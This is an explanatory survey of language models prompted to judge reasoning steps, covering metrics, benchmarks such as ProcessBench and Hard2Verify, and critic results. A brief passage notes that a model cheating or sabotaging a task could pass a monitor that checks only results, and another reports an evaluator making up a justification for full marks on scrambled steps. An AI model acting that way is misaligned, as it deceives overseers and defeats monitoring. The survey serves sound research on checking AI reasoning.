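# Prompted language models as critics of reasoning steps: noise, inconsistency, weak discrimination and joint training

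## Step-by-step reasoning and the models asked to check it

A large language model is a program that produces text, and on a hard problem it usually writes out intermediate steps before answering. A second language model can read those steps and judge which are sound. It is called a prompted critic if it relies only on written instructions and has not been trained for the task. Researchers use prompted critics to grade solutions, choose among several attempts at one problem, and produce rewards for training other models. Most published evidence about them comes from mathematics, where a step is more often clearly right or wrong than in law or medicine, so some findings may not apply to those fields.

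The reasoner is the model that writes the solution. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) distinguish the query, the reasoning trace and the answer. The trace is everything the reasoner writes between the query and the answer. Judging it piece by piece requires cutting it into steps, usually at sentence ends or blank lines, so the size of a step depends a good deal on how the reasoner writes.

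Lee and Hockenmaier distinguish four criteria for judging a reasoning step: groundedness (the step agrees with the facts in the question), validity (it contains no error of logic or calculation), coherence (earlier steps have supplied what it uses) and utility (it helps to reach the answer). A step that adds 42 to 16 is incoherent if nothing has explained the 42, even if the sum is correct. Research on critics in mathematics mostly concerns validity.

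### Right answers from wrong steps

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the two sixes gets the right answer through an invalid step. Language models do this too, and more often on harder problems. In *ProcessBench* (2024), a collection of solutions in which people marked the first error, the share of solutions with right answers that contained a wrong step rose from 3.5% on grade-school problems to 51.8% on the hardest set. Models that solve more problems do not necessarily reach right answers through faulty steps less often. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of a mathematical model called WizardMath. The newer, smaller one solved 31.0% of a set of competition problems and the older, larger one 18.7%, yet by the paper's estimate about one in six of each version's right answers rested on faulty reasoning.

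Those models date from 2023 and 2024. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) studied more recent ones in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collecting 237 solutions to 79 difficult physics questions from three models then at the frontier. Of the 154 solutions that reached the right answer, 24 contained a false step, but only two of those had a serious gap in the argument for the answer. In the other 22, the model corrected the error, made it while exploring or in a side remark, or made a slip too small to change the result. In one of the two serious cases, the model had to say whether fitting a mute to a violin raises or lowers a resonance frequency. It correctly answered "down", but its reason, that the amplitude falls, was wrong. A count of false steps therefore overstates how often a correct answer lacks a valid argument, at least for strong models, and a critic that flags every false step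 will flag many harmless ones.

One reason people want verdicts on individual steps is to train models. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, so it reinforces a solution that reached the right answer by luck as strongly as a sound one. It also gives zero to a trace with a wrong answer whether the reasoning failed in the first line or the last. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) argued in *Let's Verify Step by Step* for feedback on each step because it shows where the error is and directly rewards a model for reasoning that people endorse.

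Step verdicts also help to choose among solutions. In best-of-N, a reasoner writes N solutions to a problem and a checker picks the one it scores highest. Lightman and colleagues did this with a checker trained on step labels and solved 78.2% of a 500-problem test. Their checker beat both a checker trained on final answers and a majority vote, and its lead grew with the number of solutions.

A proof has no short final answer to compare with a key, so a grader must go through the argument. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, point out that human experts cannot audit every attempt a model makes during training. Yeadon and colleagues add a safety reason for checking the steps. A model that cheats or sabotages a task may reach an acceptable result by unacceptable means, and a monitor that checks only results will pass it. Their data contain ordinary mistakes and no deliberate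 deception, so the similarity to such cases is only structural.

### Where step verdicts come from

Human annotation is the oldest and most expensive source of step labels. Lightman and colleagues paid people to mark about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. Harder material takes far longer to label. Pandit and colleagues needed over 500 hours of expert labour for 1,860 steps of olympiad-level solutions, or about 16 minutes a step, including review. Annotators also disagree about where errors occur. When Yeadon and colleagues had six annotators mark the same 18 physics solutions, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on exactly which step contained the first error. Some of that disagreement carries over into any score for a critic's ability to locate errors.

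A process reward model is a language model trained to give each step of a solution a numerical score. Running it takes little compute, since one pass scores every step, and the main burden is obtaining the labels it learns from. Developers have tried to avoid human labels by sampling many continuations from a given step and counting how many reach the right answer. Pandit and colleagues object that this count measures whether a step could lead to a correct answer, not whether the step is correct. Xia and colleagues trained a model on human labels and compared it with one that other researchers had built from the same base model, using an automatically labelled set about six times as large. The model trained on human labels was better at finding errors in solutions to competition problems, and Xia and colleagues attribute the gap to noise in the automatic labels.

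More recent attempts to label steps automatically have had mixed results. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a process reward model trained on automatic pseudo-labels scored very low at finding the first error. *PRO-Step* (2026) used a language model to label the steps taken by models that answer questions by searching documents. Its labels matched a human audit on 84% of steps. In a second audit, by a frontier model, agreement was very high on answer steps but little better than chance on intermediate reasoning steps. *LeanPRM* (2026) labels steps by checking them formally in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs, and uses those labels to train a checker that reads ordinary prose.

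Prompted critics need no labels or training. An engineer writes instructions, adds the problem and the solution, and gets a verdict on each step, usually with a rationale (the critic's explanation for its verdict). The approach requires more computation at the time of use, because the critic must generate text for everything it judges, and asking it several times multiplies that computation. Xia and colleagues note that the approach usually calls for a very powerful model, often a proprietary one whose workings outsiders cannot inspect. How much reliability it sacrifices is disputed.

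Prompted critics are easily confused with generative verifiers and with the critics used in reinforcement learning. A generative verifier also writes a rationale and a verdict, but its developers have trained it to do so. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, "critic" has long meant a component that estimates how much reward the learner can expect from its current state. It does not judge whether a step is valid.

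### How to measure a critic

Two rates describe a critic that answers yes or no. The detection rate is the share of wrong steps that it flags as wrong. The acceptance rate is the share of right steps that it lets through. Researchers apply both to whole solutions as well. Write D for detection and A for acceptance; then

- balanced accuracy = (D + A) / 2
- balanced F1 = 2DA / (D + A)

Balanced accuracy is the plain average, and guessing yields 50%. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean, which drops towards zero if either rate does. It differs from the F1 score of statistics textbooks, which combines precision and recall. Imagine three critics reading the same 100 steps, of which 20 are wrong and 80 right:

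| Critic | Wrong steps flagged | Right steps accepted | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 of 20 (0%) | 80 of 80 (100%) | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| Flags nearly everything | 19 of 20 (95%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 27% | 52.5% | 18.1% |
| Tells them apart, imperfectly | 14 of 20 (70%) | 64 of 80 (80%) | 78% | 75% | 74.7% |

The useless critic in the top row has the highest plain accuracy because most steps are right, while the trigger-happy critic has the highest detection rate. DeepSeek-V4-Flash behaved much like the trigger-happy critic when Yeadon and colleagues tested eight models as monitors. It had the highest detection rate of the eight, flagging 97.2% of the solutions that contained an error, but it accepted only 7.8% of the clean ones, for a balanced accuracy of 52.5%.

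Self-consistency measures something separate, namely whether a critic repeats itself. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, put the same proof to the same model three times with the same prompt and counted the share of proofs on which all three verdicts agreed. A critic that tosses a fair coin scores 25% on this measure. One that gives its usual verdict nine times in ten, independently on each run, scores 73%. The critic that accepts everything scores a perfect 100%, so a high figure is no evidence of good judgement. (An unrelated technique, also called self-consistency, takes the most common answer among many sampled solutions.)

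The original papers define "positive" differently, so readers should check its meaning before comparing numbers. Pandit and colleagues treat a correct step as the positive case, so their false negative is a correct step that the critic rejected. Naik and colleagues use "false negative" for the opposite mistake, a flawed proof that the critic accepted. Xia and colleagues use "false positive" for a solution with a right answer but wrong steps, which is the reasoner's error and doesn't involve a critic. The terms "detection rate" and "acceptance rate" avoid this ambiguity.

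### The charge against prompted critics

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, propose training the critic together with the reasoner. They argue that human step labels are costly and subjective, and that prompted critics are cheaper but their judgements "can sometimes be noisy, inconsistent, and less discriminative". This criticism of prompted critics appears only in that sentence of the introduction, which gives no measurements and doesn't define the three terms.

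The sentence before it cites three works as examples of methods that prompt language models to judge steps, but all three train their evaluator.

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, fine-tuned small Gemma models to write a rationale and then answer yes or no to whether a solution is correct. The verdict covers the whole solution, although the rationale goes through it step by step. As a baseline, they prompted Gemini 1.0 Pro, a more capable model, to write 32 rationales per solution and took a majority vote. It did worse than the fine-tuned verifiers at picking correct solutions to grade-school problems.

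*LLM Critics Help Catch Bugs in Mathematics* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) uses a prompted model, GPT-4, only to help make training data. When GPT-4 judged steps unaided, it was right on 85.1% of them for grade-school problems and 59.7% for competition problems. Gao and colleagues considered this too inaccurate to use, so they gave GPT-4 the correct labels and asked it only to explain them. They then trained a verifier, first on 30,000 of these explanations and then on plain right-or-wrong labels.

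Xia and colleagues trained their evaluator, ReasonEval, on the human labels that Lightman's team had released. Prompted GPT-4 was again a baseline. On solutions that all had correct final answers, GPT-4 had a conventional F1 score of 61.0 for locating wrong steps, and the best version of ReasonEval scored 77.5. On a set of grade-school problems, GPT-4 was slightly better at detecting whether a solution contained an error (81.7 against 81.0) but worse at locating the error (69.0 against 73.5). *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) still uses ReasonEval to score solutions.

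So the cited papers do not fit the description, but their baselines give the criticism some support. Prompted models from 2023 and 2024 mostly separated right from wrong less well than trained evaluators did. The baselines provide much less evidence about noise, and they are not enough to establish how the far stronger models of 2026 behave.

The three words are also worth pulling apart, because they name different faults and one remedy will not serve for all of them.

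**Noise** is random variation in a critic's verdicts on the same step under the same prompt. Self-consistency measures it, and combining repeated runs can reduce it. If a critic is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent between runs, a majority vote over three runs is right 78.4% of the time.

**Inconsistency**, as distinct from noise, means that a critic's verdict depends on things that should not matter, such as the phrasing of the instructions. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven critics 82 flawed solutions with wrong answers and told them that each wrong answer was the certified correct one. The share of solutions the critics flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they saw the true answer, although the reasoning was identical. Randomness cannot explain this drop, because the models ran at a setting that nearly eliminates it. Gao and colleagues found that models, sometimes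 even GPT-4, also contradicted themselves within a single response by marking a step as wrong but passing the solution as a whole, or the reverse.

**Weak discrimination** is the failure to tell wrong steps from right ones, and it can occur without noise. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) describes an evaluator that solved the problem again and confirmed the final answer without detecting that the steps were in scrambled order. Another detected that the order was reversed and made up a justification for full marks. This failure shows up in balanced accuracy but not in self-consistency. Voting does not help either, because a critic that accepts the same flawed step on every run will still accept it after a vote.

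## How a prompted critic turns a solution into step verdicts

To get step verdicts from a general language model, an engineer splits the solution into steps, chooses what else the model will see, writes the question, lets the model reason, and extracts a label from its output. If the application needs a single score, the engineer then combines the labels into one. A solution from *ProcessBench* provides a simple example.

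### One flawed solution and its critique

The problem asks for the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote a solution in five steps, numbered from 0:

| Step | What the solution asserts | Is it sound? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cosine repeats every 360° | Yes |
| 1 | 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208° | Yes |
| 2 | cos θ = cos(180° − θ), so cos 208° = cos(−28°) | No |
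| 3 | Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28° | True, but the angle comes from step 2 |
| 4 | n = 28 | No |

The correct identity is cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ. Step 2 drops the minus sign, so it equates cos 208° (about −0.883) with cos(−28°) (about +0.883). The solution needed a different identity, cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which turns 208° into 152°. Cosine takes each value only once between 0° and 180°, so 152 is the only answer.

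The critic's prompt contains the problem and the five steps, with each step between numbered tags. The critic must critique each step in turn, then give the number of the earliest step with an error, or −1 if there is none. It must put that number in a box at the end so that a program can find it. The prompt doesn't supply the right answer or define "error".

*ProcessBench* prints the critique that QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model built for long reasoning, wrote in reply. The model marks step 0 as correct, and does the same for step 1 after checking the subtraction. At step 2 it rechecks the identity, lists several related ones, and states that cosine is negative at 208°. It then tests the identity at 30° and finds a counterexample, since cos 30° is √3/2 but cos 150° is −√3/2. The critique gives the correct version, with the minus sign, and ends with a boxed 2, which matches the human label.

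The critic found the error without solving the problem, and the answer, 152, appears nowhere in its text. Its verdict is correct, but its explanation wrongly attributes cos θ = cos(360° − θ) to a symmetry about 360°. The identity expresses symmetry about 180°. The solution had correctly mentioned that symmetry but gave the formula for a reflection about 90°. A benchmark that checks only the boxed number misses such mistakes in the critic's explanation.

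### Cutting the solution and choosing the context

Splitting solutions at blank lines gives uneven steps. *ProcessBench* found that some solutions were split so finely that a step was not a complete thought, while others packed several inferences into one long paragraph. It removed all the line breaks and asked Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to insert new ones at logical boundaries without changing the content. One solution about the foci of an ellipse went from many single lines and formulas to four steps. The model altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of solutions, and *ProcessBench* dropped any solution whose final answer had changed.

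The reasoner can also mark its own steps, which requires control over its prompt. Yeadon and colleagues told their reasoners to number every step and put one logical operation in each, and Pandit and colleagues had theirs wrap each step in tags. Liu and colleagues instead merge neighbouring segments into longer slices. With longer units, the critic has fewer verdicts to produce, but each verdict locates an error less precisely.

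Most critics are given the problem and the whole solution. A critic can also be shown the solution one step at a time, with later steps hidden, and asked whether the newest step introduces an error. This setup is necessary for interrupting a reasoner before it finishes, but it takes one call per step, and false alarms accumulate. If a critic wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, independently each time, a sound ten-step solution gets through without a flag only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). Yeadon and colleagues tried both setups on eight models. Mean balanced accuracy was 61.4% for the step-by-step version and 63.7% for the whole-solution version. The step-by-step version identified the exact first false step in 19.6% of flawed solutions, compared with 26.1% for the whole-solution version.

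The prompt may also give the critic the correct final answer. In the same study, providing an answer certified as correct raised mean balanced accuracy from 63.7% to 79.6%, and providing one labelled unverified raised it to 71.2%. The gain in detection came from solutions with wrong final answers, where a mismatch with the certified answer reveals that there is an error somewhere, even if the critic checks none of the steps. Yeadon and colleagues found no evidence of improvement on solutions that had a false step but a correct final answer. They also calculated that a rule that only compares final answers would have a balanced accuracy of 88.8% on their data. A high score for a critic that has the answer is therefore weak evidence that it can check reasoning.

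*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) tells a model that the final answer of its own earlier solution is wrong, so at least one step must contain an error, and requires it to name exactly one step. This tests the model's ability to locate an error separately from its ability to notice one. A critic with this prompt cannot accept a sound solution. A second version of the prompt, for cases where the model has only its own check to go on, tells it that the answer is probably wrong and allows it to return 0 for "no error".

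### The question and the form of the answer

The first-error task yields one number per solution. Pandit and colleagues also use a prompt that asks for a yes or no on every step, given as a comma-separated list after the reasoning. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses that prompt as its baseline for direct judging and limits the justification to one or two sentences per step. The list carries more information, since a five-step solution has 32 possible lists but only 6 possible answers to the first-error question. The first "no" in the list marks the first error, and the list also judges the steps after it, which the first-error task does not. Which prompt gives better results depends on the model.

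A verdict on the whole solution can come from asking the critic directly or from its list of step verdicts. Pandit and colleagues use the list and fail the solution if any step gets a "no". Testing the critic on the overall verdict is more forgiving than testing it on each step, because a critic that puts the error in the wrong step of a flawed solution still gets the overall verdict right.

Some faults, such as answering a different question from the one posed, don't belong to any particular step. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) asks the model for no step labels. It prompts the model to list every concrete, checkable error, starting with faults of overall strategy. Further prompts direct the model to particular excerpts but still include the full solution.

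A yes or no also doesn't show how close the decision was. One remedy is to ask for a number. Yeadon and colleagues had their critics state the probability, from 0 to 100, that the solution contained an error, which lets a user flag only the solutions above some threshold. The other remedy is to use the model's internal probabilities. At each point in its output, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If the verdict must be "yes" or "no", an engineer can record the probability of "yes" at that point instead of the word itself. This separates a probability of 0.97 from one of 0.55, both of which would normally come out as "yes". The trained verifiers of Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues score solutions in this way. The method requires access to the probabilities, which some commercial providers do not expose.

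The model writes from beginning to end, so a rationale can influence the verdict only if it comes first. *ProcessBench* and Pandit and colleagues put the reasoning first in their prompts. Yeadon and colleagues asked for the verdict, the step number and the confidence, then a one-sentence reason, and allowed no other text. A model that reasons privately before it replies can still work through the solution first, so this restriction mainly affects models without that ability. Liu and colleagues asked for a brief analysis before the verdict and a short rationale after it.

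Prompts also differ in the attitude they instruct the model to take. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) uses a prompt that describes the model as a strict and reliable mathematics grader. It also reproduces a prompt for FARE-20B, a trained evaluator, with instructions to consider each step separately and avoid biases such as favouring steps of a certain length.

### From text to label to score

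A program then searches the critic's text for the box or the verdict line, and sometimes finds neither. Yeadon and colleagues excluded 3 of 237 solutions from the results for Fable 5, one of the strongest models they tested, because it gave no valid verdict on them despite several retries. In live use, someone would have to decide whether a missing verdict counts as a pass.

If the critic has judged the same solution several times, a vote can combine the labels. For its main results, *ProcessBench* had each open model judge every solution eight times and used the model's most common answer.

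Combining labels across steps is less straightforward. Suppose a critic labels the five steps of the cosine solution yes, yes, no, no, no. The first-error answer is 2 (counting from zero), the overall verdict is a fail, and the share of sound steps is 0.4. Liu and colleagues use a similar average, taken over slices, as part of the reward for their reasoner. Unlike the other two results, the average also depends on how the critic labels the steps after the first error.

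*ProcessBench* converts the step scores of process reward models into a prediction of the first wrong step, so that these models can be compared with prompted critics. For models with numerical scores, it picks the first step that scores below a threshold. It uses the threshold that worked best on grade-school problems for the harder sets as well.

### How ProcessBench got its labels

*ProcessBench* contains 3,400 solutions to problems from four public test sets: 400 from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and 1,000 each from MATH (competition problems), OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (both olympiad level). Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. They ranged from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The team chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. Because many solutions with right answers contained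 a wrong step, the finished set has 2,221 flawed solutions and 1,179 sound ones.

The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had passed a qualifying examination. Although they only had to find errors in solutions, they still hesitated when they were unsure how a problem should be solved. The team therefore gave them reference solutions but told them to check each step anyway. The critics in the benchmark get no reference solutions, so it is hard to compare their performance directly with the annotators'.

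Three annotators read each solution. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth and then, if needed, a fifth, until three gave the same answer. If no three of the five agreed, the team discarded the solution. The team discarded about 30% of solutions over the whole process. It also removed the under 1% of solutions that had a wrong final answer but no error that the annotators had found.

The share of the remaining solutions on which the first three annotators all agreed fell as the problems got harder:

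| Problem set | Flawed solutions | Sound solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Part of the gap between the columns comes from the task itself. Annotators who agree that a solution is flawed can still name different steps, whereas there is only one way to call a solution sound. Of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions, 26.6% needed all five annotators, so two of the five experts gave a different answer from the final label. A critic that misses the label on one of these solutions may have given the same answer as one of those two experts. Discarding the solutions on which experts disagreed most has the opposite effect. *ProcessBench* acknowledges that this may bias the mix of problems and that some labels on the hardest ones may still be wrong.

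Results in physics are similar. In the pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators agreed on the exact first false step only 43% of the time and came within one step of each other 64% of the time. In the main study, the researchers compared physicists' labels with labels that two AI models reached through a structured debate. When both labels identified a step, it was the same step in 51.4% of cases, compared with 15.1% for random placement.

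### What counts as a wrong step

Some of this disagreement is about what counts as a wrong step. Under the narrowest definition, a step is wrong if it contains a false claim. Yeadon and colleagues come close to this definition by labeling the earliest false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the solution's own earlier reasoning. Their rules count a false remark as an error even if it has no bearing on the result, but not a plausible unsupported claim or a skipped derivation.

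A mathematical proof has to meet a higher standard because its purpose is to justify a conclusion. *ProcessBench* counts a missing condition or justification as an error if it affects the validity of the solution. Pandit and colleagues told their annotators to reject unfounded leaps and to check that the assumptions of every theorem hold where a solution uses it. If a solution says that a second case follows "by a similar argument", the annotator has to verify that it does. A true statement without adequate support can therefore be marked wrong in olympiad mathematics but accepted in the physics study.

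Definitions also differ on whether to count errors that the reasoner later repairs. Yeadon and colleagues label them as errors. *InT* (2026) has the model look for the first "critical" error, which must disrupt the current line of reasoning and go uncorrected in later steps. The method rewrites a step so that the solution avoids the error, and a mistake that the reasoner has already fixed needs no rewriting. The prompt in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* asks for the step where a key decision derailed the reasoning, which need not be the first false step. In an example that Yeadon and colleagues gave their annotators, step 2 of a solution misstates the height from which a body falls, and step 7 makes a separate mistake that determines the numerical answer. Their rule selects step 2, while a search for the derailing step could reasonably select step 7.

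The remaining dispute concerns steps that rest on an earlier error. In a grade-school problem from *ProcessBench*, neighbours put 18 pink plastic flamingos on Sue's lawn on Friday. On Saturday they paint a third of them white, and on Sunday they add 18 more pink ones. The question is how many more pink flamingos than white there are, and the answer is 30 − 6 = 24. The solution below gets 30, because step 1 counts the six white flamingos as pink too. Pandit and colleagues did not label this solution, but their rules settle how they would have done so:

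| Step | What the solution asserts | *ProcessBench* | Rules of Pandit and colleagues | Ignoring inherited errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Friday: 18 pink | Right (implied) | Right | Right |
| 1 | Saturday: 12 + 6 = 18 pink, and 6 white | First error | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2 | Sunday: 18 + 18 = 36 pink, and 6 white | No label | Wrong | Right |
| 3 | 36 − 6 = 30 more pink than white | No label | Wrong | Right |

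*ProcessBench* stops at the first error because it is debatable whether later steps are correct. A later step can use correct algebra but start from a wrong value. Pandit and colleagues grade such steps strictly, as in competitions where a proof must be correct throughout to earn full marks. Their instructions give the example of a solution that claims 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8. Both steps count as wrong, even though 3 + 5 is 8. In the flamingo solution, 25% of the steps are right under this rule, compared with 75% if an inherited error does not count against a step. Step 3 of the cosine solution is even harder to judge, because cos(−28°) = cos 28° is true whatever came before it, and the strict rule marks it wrong only because the angle came from step 2.

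A critic can apply a definition only if its prompt contains one. Yeadon and colleagues pasted their annotation rules into the critics' prompts, so people and models worked to the same standard. Pandit and colleagues told their critics about errors carried forward, but their yes/no prompt does not mention insufficient justification, which was one of their annotators' grounds for rejecting a step. It also omits the annotators' instruction to mark the last step wrong when a proof as a whole leaves out a case. When Pandit and colleagues examined one critic's mistakes by hand, they found that it repeatedly accepted claims with too little support. The critic may have made some of those mistakes because of what the prompt left out, not because it was unable to see the gap.

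## How well critics separate wrong steps from right ones

In December 2024 the team behind *ProcessBench* tested 19 prompted critics and six process reward models on its 3,400 solutions. All of those models are now obsolete, but their scores show how differently critics can fail. A critic earned credit on a flawed solution only by naming the exact first wrong step, and on a sound one only by flagging nothing. These are the results for eight of the models on MATH, the set of competition problems:

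| Model | Detection | Acceptance | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.9% | 2.7% | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 3.4% | 98.3% | 6.5 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B (process reward model) | 18.0% | 82.0% | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43.3% | 94.6% | 59.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K (process reward model) | 48.0% | 90.1% | 62.6 |
| GPT-4o | 54.4% | 76.6% | 63.6 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 78.1% | 79.3% | 78.7 |
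| o1-mini | 83.5% | 95.1% | 88.9 |

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B accepted nearly everything, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected nearly every sound solution. The Llama model's detection rate of 41.9% overstates its ability to find errors, because many of the errors in this set fall in the first four steps and a critic that always objects early will often hit one. GPT-4o missed almost half the errors and rejected nearly a quarter of the sound solutions. Only o1-mini, a model specialised for reasoning, did well at both detecting errors and accepting sound solutions.

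Every model did worse on harder problems, though in different ways. Between the grade-school set and Omni-MATH, the hardest set, Llama-3.3-70B's detection rate fell from 72.5% to 28.2%, while its acceptance rate stayed above 90%. GPT-4o's detection rate fell from 70.0% to 45.2%, and its acceptance rate fell from 91.2% to 65.6%.

Prompted critics still compared well with the trained models of the day. The five process reward models released by other groups had balanced F1 scores between 26.6 and 42.1, averaged over the four problem sets, and 11 of the 19 prompted critics beat all five. *ProcessBench* added a sixth model of its own, trained on the human labels released by Lightman and colleagues. It averaged 56.5 with only 7 billion parameters, and only five prompted critics did better. In 2024, then, a prompted critic was usually a better choice than an open process reward model trained on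 automatic labels, but training on good human labels removed most of that advantage.

### Hard2Verify

The solutions in *ProcessBench* came from open models, many of them small. In October 2025 Pandit and colleagues released Hard2Verify, which tests whether critics can check the strongest models' work on problems that few people can solve. They took 80 problems from ten recent olympiads and similar contests, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam competition. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and the team kept 200 of them. Of these solutions, 78.5% answer open-ended questions, where a critic cannot rely on having seen the final answer before. Annotators judged 1,080 of the 1,860 steps right and 780 wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were fully correct.

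Pandit and colleagues tested 23 prompted models and six process reward models as critics on this material. The table shows results for eight of the 29. The first three columns of figures cover verdicts on individual steps, and the last covers the first-error task.

| Critic | Wrong steps detected | Right steps accepted | Balanced accuracy, steps | Balanced F1, first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.7% | 94.4% | 86.5% | 69.7 |
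| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 88.2% | 83.4% | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 61.7% | 94.5% | 78.1% | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.7% | 97.5% | 70.6% | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.6% | 93.0% | 65.3% | 34.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.1% | 98.2% | 56.2% | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (process reward model) | 22.1% | 89.5% | 55.8% | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10.1% | 98.4% | 54.3% | 2.5 |

The acceptance rates are all high and close together, while the detection rates run from 10% to 79%. Weak critics fail here by marking almost every step correct. None of the 23 prompted models behaves like the Llama-3.1-8B of 2024, which rejected almost everything. Llama-3.3-70B had averaged 58.0 on *ProcessBench* but scored 2.5 on the first-error task, entirely because it missed errors. It accepted 97.6% of the sound solutions and found the first error in 1.3% of the flawed ones. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B also dropped, from 78.3 to 37.3,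 even though it was trained for the task.

GPT-5 scored much lower on the first-error task than on separate steps because locating an error is harder than noticing one. GPT-5 rejected at least one step in 93.7% of the flawed solutions when it judged steps separately. When asked for the first error, it named the right step in only 62.7% of them. Pandit and colleagues treat 50 as the score for guessing on both tasks, but that is too high for the first-error task. Solutions average 9.3 steps, so a critic that tossed a coin to decide whether a solution had an error, then picked a step at random, would find about 5% of first errors and have a balanced F1 near 10. Most of the first-error scores are therefore poor but better than chance. They also measure acceptance of correct solutions imprecisely, because the reported rates imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions had no errors.

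Pandit and colleagues used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 as both solvers and critics, so they could examine how each judged its own work. GPT-5 and Gemini were more likely to accept a right step if they had written it. Gemini accepted 92.9% of its own right steps and 85.1% of GPT-5's. Both also had their lowest detection rates on Gemini's wrong steps, so at least part of Gemini's difficulty with its own errors comes from those errors being hard for any critic to spot. Gemini may also repeat mistakes from solving when it checks its own steps. Claude Sonnet 4's errors were the easiest for all three critics to catch.

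Pandit and colleagues also used these data to compare solving with checking. For each problem, they measured the share of steps a model got right as a solver and the share of those same steps it judged correctly as a critic. The second share was higher on all but a few problems, and they conclude that a critic may not need to be as strong as the reasoner it checks. But this test is easy to pass. A critic that accepts every step is correct on exactly the steps the solver got right, so its two shares are equal. To do better, it only has to reject more wrong steps than right ones, even if it catches few errors. Claude Sonnet 4 scored higher as a critic even though it missed more than half of the wrong steps in the benchmark.

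### Models released in 2026

The best prompted critic with published step-level results from 2026 finds roughly four in five wrong steps in olympiad solutions. In research proofs, a newer model that simply reads the proof finds about half the errors.

Scores on Hard2Verify have shown little progress since GPT-5. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the benchmark's original prompt and got a balanced F1 on steps of 85.3, against 85.8 for GPT-5. Some of the gap to a perfect score may come from the labels, given how often experts disagree about errors. The researchers then used their own prompt, which asks for a list of specific defects and counts every unlisted step as right. With that prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 71.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5 and GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model, 69.4. Opus 4.6 tended to accept steps. It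 detected 62.5% of the wrong steps, and 81.7% of the steps it flagged were wrong. Its scores imply that it accepted about 90% of the right steps.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's score is well below the 83.1 of its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but this is weak evidence of a decline. Under the new prompt, the critic must leave out any criticism it cannot make specific, which could easily lower detection. GPT-5.4 lost only 1.4 points when the prompt changed, but other models may have lost more.

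*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on the first-error task with two new collections of proofs, one of 350 olympiad-style proofs in algebra and number theory and the other of 200 university-level proofs. GPT-4o, by then an old model, wrote the proofs, and experts labelled them. "Verdict" is the share of proofs that the critic correctly called sound or flawed. "Exact" also requires the critic to identify the first wrong step when the proof is flawed.

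| Critic | Olympiad, exact | Olympiad, verdict | University, exact | University, verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 87.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.7% | 89.1% | 64.5% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 82.9% | 70.0% | 77.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 57.7% | 78.6% | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.7% | 76.0% | 61.0% | 76.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.0% | 71.1% | 72.0% | 82.0% |

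These are plain accuracies, so they can't be compared directly with balanced scores. The models' ranking changes with the set of proofs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came last on the olympiad proofs and second on the university ones. Accuracy also varies by branch of mathematics. GPT-5.4's exact accuracy was 92.5% in abstract algebra, 68% in real analysis and 50% in convex analysis, though the last figure is based on only 30 proofs.

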